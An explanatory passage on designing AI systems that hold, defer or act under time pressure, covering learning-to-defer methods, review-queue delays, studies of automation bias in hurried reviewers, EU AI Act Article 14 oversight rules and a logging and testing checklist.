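Pausing is much safer for an agent that is about to pay an $8,000 invoice and finds that the supplier's bank details have changed. If the agent holds the payment while an employee phones the supplier, the company may incur a $40 late fee. If the agent pays a fraudster, the company may lose the full $8,000. Holding the payment is better whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 0.5% (40 / 8,000). But if the payment is a deposit on a building and the buyer will lose the sale unless it is paid by 5 p.m., the agent needs to reach a person well before then.

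Simply waiting can have very different effects:

| Undecided case | What happens if the system simply waits | Safer default action |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with new bank details | The money stays in the account | Hold the payment and alert an employee before it is due |
| Unidentified object near a moving car | The car keeps its speed | Slow down gently while checking |
| Possible medical emergency at home | The patient stays at home | Send the patient in if no decision comes by a set time |
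| Doubtful temperature reading in a laboratory | The heater stays on | Switch the heater off, if the experiment can cool safely |

A designer should choose the default action before the system goes into use and make sure it works if the model stops responding. For example, a separate timer can switch off a heater even if the model has crashed. The default may also need to change as the wait gets longer. An agent can hold an invoice in the morning without alerting anyone, then message an employee at noon and phone a manager at three.

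### Passing a case to someone who will do better

Deferring to a person is worthwhile only if they are likely to do better than the system. Chow's rule for refusing a case assigns the same penalty to every refusal, whoever takes the case next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that also accounts for how accurate that person is on each kind of case.

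They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is unreliable when the cancer has no pigment. A model that defers based only on its own uncertainty would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should make the decision itself.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss for the model and the person together:

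total loss = average of [(1 − *r*) × model's loss + *r* × person's loss]

Here *r* is 1 if the model hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. When every error counts equally and *c* is the cost of asking the person, the total is lowest if the model hands over a case whenever

chance that the person is wrong + *c* < chance that the model is wrong

The penalty for asking, *c*, has to be in the same units as the penalty for an error. If asking is a fiftieth as bad as an error, *c* is 0.02. When some errors do more harm than others, the designer should use expected losses instead of error probabilities.

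Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 photographs of skin, and *c* is 0.02:

| Type of case | Number | Model wrong | Doctor wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 800 | 4% | 6% | Model |
| Unclear pigmented mark | 150 | 20% | 8% | Doctor |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 50 | 30% | 40% | Model |

The model makes 77 errors if it decides every case. If it hands over every case where its chance of error exceeds 10%, the total falls to 64. If it follows the rule above, the total falls to 59, and the doctor reviews 50 fewer photographs than with the 10% threshold. Neither the model nor the doctor is accurate on melanoma without pigment, so the clinic should also consider a third option, such as taking a tissue sample.

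A developer can train the model to choose between answering and handing over. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "hand over" to the model's list of possible answers, then trains it on past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's decision. Training the model to answer and hand over at the same time can work better than adding deferral to a finished model. For example, if a doctor already handles one group of patients perfectly, training can fit a simple model to the other patients.

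The method depends on good records of the person's decisions. Madras and colleagues tested their version with simulated decision-makers because real data were hard to obtain. They also warn that if the person is biased against a group, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases. Records from a calm week may also overstate reviewers' accuracy during a busy one.

### How a review queue changes the calculation

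The delay from asking a person also depends on how many other cases are waiting. A reviewer who can handle 15 cases an hour can still build up a backlog when 14 arrive, because some cases arrive close together and some take longer than average. The reviewer can't use idle time in the morning to clear a backlog that forms in the afternoon.

The simplest queueing model makes the delay easy to calculate. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary randomly around an average, following an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and a few take very long. The reviewer takes cases in order, nobody leaves the queue, and the system has been running long enough to settle down. The average time from arrival to completed review is then

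average time = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

At 12 arrivals an hour, this is 1 / (15 − 12) of an hour, or 20 minutes. The table shows what happens as the reviewer gets busier, and what a second reviewer would do:

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewers | Time each reviewer is busy | Average time to clear | One case in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
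| 12 | 1 | 80% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 14 | 1 | 93% | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 14.5 | 1 | 97% | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 14 | 2 | 47% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

When 15 or more cases arrive an hour, a single reviewer's queue keeps growing. Real arrivals are often less regular than in the model, because one fault or news event can produce many doubtful cases at once. Actual waits may therefore be longer.

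Each case also delays the ones behind it. At 12 arrivals an hour, adding a case increases the total waiting and review time by an average of 100 minutes, only 20 of which are that case's own time. At 14 an hour, it adds 15 hours. A system that decides whether to hand over a case based only on that case's own wait will hand over too many cases.

In the earlier triage example, handing a patient to a nurse carried a loss of 2. Suppose the nurse's time accounts for 1 of this and a five-minute wait, at 0.2 a minute, accounts for the other 1. A five-minute wait fits a service with two nurses and 14 patients an hour. With only one nurse, the average wait is an hour and the loss rises to 13, compared with 4.5 for sending the patient straight to hospital. Once the wait exceeds 17.5 minutes, the chatbot should send such patients straight to hospital instead of handing them to a nurse.

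A system should therefore check the length of the review queue before it defers a case. When reviewers are busy, it can decide more of the low-risk cases itself, and reviewers can take urgent cases first instead of working in order of arrival. If the system is too unreliable to decide any more cases, the company needs more reviewers or fewer users.

### Reviewing AI advice in a hurry

A busy reviewer may also check each case less carefully. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The staff did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

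They relied more on the AI with the countdown. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few for confidence in that difference.

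The AI still helped overall. Hurried staff were off by an average of 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI, which was slightly better than their 13.6 alone without a countdown. The AI round always came second, so familiarity with the images may explain part of the gain. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a long queue, which can continue all day.

Doctors handling emergencies may benefit from AI advice too. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians had limited time to decide whether simulated injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They were more likely to be right with a simulated AI system that summarised the patient's information and then recommended treatment than with no AI, even though some of its recommendations were wrong. The summary alone made no significant difference, and neither version slowed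 them down.

The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed an opinion, so they could check their decision against it. In a real emergency, the system may not be able to detect when all the important facts have arrived, so the advice is harder to time.

The order of information seems to matter more when people are short of time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier studies of people who weren't experts in the task. In one, people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, people decided for themselves first, and those with more time were more willing to change their decision to match the AI's advice. In both, people under time pressure tended to stay with whatever came first.

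Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice protects them from wrong advice, but it may also lead them to ignore good advice when they are rushed. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports a similar result for essay writing. People with too little time wrote better essays if they could use AI from the start, while those with enough time tended to do better by working alone first.

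### Whether a forced pause helps

Some products make reviewers wait before they can approve a recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested a ten-second pause with members of the public answering science questions. The pause came after the AI's answer appeared, and only when the person's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. With the pause, people accepted fewer wrong AI answers. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message, shown before the answer when trust was low, didn't make people better at judging whether to accept the answer.

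In a separate diagnosis task, doctors also relied too much on the AI when their trust was high, accepting 26% of its wrong answers compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Showing them a reason the AI might be wrong reduced this over-reliance, but Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test the pause on doctors. Participants also reported their trust after every question, whereas a real product would have to estimate it. None of the estimation methods the researchers tried worked well.

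What people do during a pause may matter more than its length. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, studied 398 people who wrote a short essay and then looked for errors in AI-written passages. In one group, the AI would write text only after participants had stated a position and supported it with an argument. In a second group, the AI became available after the same wait, whatever participants had written. The first group later checked the passages faster than the second, and about as accurately. The task wasn't urgent, and the researchers recruited the second group later, so this is only modest evidence about human review of urgent decisions.

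Methods that force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a study of pauses and clarifying remarks in conversations with AI, which found that people skimmed when there was too little interruption and were burdened when there was too much.

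A short pause in each review can also cause a much longer delay in the queue. If reviews average four minutes, adding ten seconds to each cuts a reviewer's capacity from 15 cases an hour to 14.4. With 12 arrivals an hour, the average time to clear a case, including waiting, rises from 20 minutes to 25. With 14, it rises from one hour to two and a half. A company should therefore use pauses mainly for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, and give the reviewer something specific to check, such as the strongest evidence against the recommendation.

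The design of the review screen also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, reviewers in a hurry have a reason to approve. A company that wants explanations could also ask for them in a random sample of approvals.

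### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those used for emergency patient triage. Under Article 14, companies that provide such systems must make it possible for the people overseeing them to do the following, where appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
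- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system with a button or similar procedure

Algolia's *Article 14* reproduces much of this wording. Under the Act, the stop procedure should also bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which may require more than switching it off. If a stop button in a moving car turned off the driving software without braking or handing control to a driver, it would make the situation worse.

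These requirements don't apply yet. The EU delayed them in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage, will apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover will apply from August 2, 2028.

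Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing a case and no maximum length for a queue. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still miss errors because 14 cases arrive every hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. The organisation using the system usually controls staffing and workload, so it should set these limits itself.

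According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers of high-risk systems will also have to keep a system and plan for monitoring them after release. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance with a template, the article adds.

### What to log and test

A company doesn't need to wait for the template. It can start with this checklist:

1. Record when each event happened, when the necessary facts became available, when the system or reviewer decided, and when the action took effect. For reviewed cases, separate the time in the queue from the time spent reading. Look at the slowest cases as well as the average.

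2. Count the cases that missed their deadline, and record what the default action did in each one. Test the default by disconnecting the model and by leaving the review queue unattended for an hour, using simulated cases if real ones could cause harm.

3. Log every time the system changes its classification or recommendation before acting, and every decision that somebody later reverses. Repeated changes should trigger a cautious action or a review. In Tempe, they could have told the car to slow down.

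4. Measure how often reviewers override the system, but don't treat a low rate as proof that it is accurate. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override only 1%, they miss at least four errors out of five. Insert some cases with known errors to find out how many reviewers catch, and compare busy hours with quiet ones.

5. Test the queue at the highest load the company expects, including a sudden burst of difficult cases. Check that urgent cases still reach a reviewer in time and that the system defers less when handing over would do more harm than deciding.

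6. Look for harm from haste in a random sample of quick decisions, including those that nobody complained about. For each error, ask whether more reasoning, another fact or a person could have prevented it in the time available.

7. Look for harm from waiting in the cases the system held or handed over. Record whether a patient got worse, a price moved or a customer missed a deadline. Compare similar cases, because reviewers may deal with the most urgent ones first, which can make long waits look harmless.

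8. Put both kinds of harm in the same units and use them to adjust the limits. If holding doubtful payments prevents $30,000 of fraud a month but causes $12,000 in late fees, the policy is worth keeping. If $9,000 of those fees comes from small invoices that account for only $1,000 of the fraud, the company should pay those invoices without holding them.
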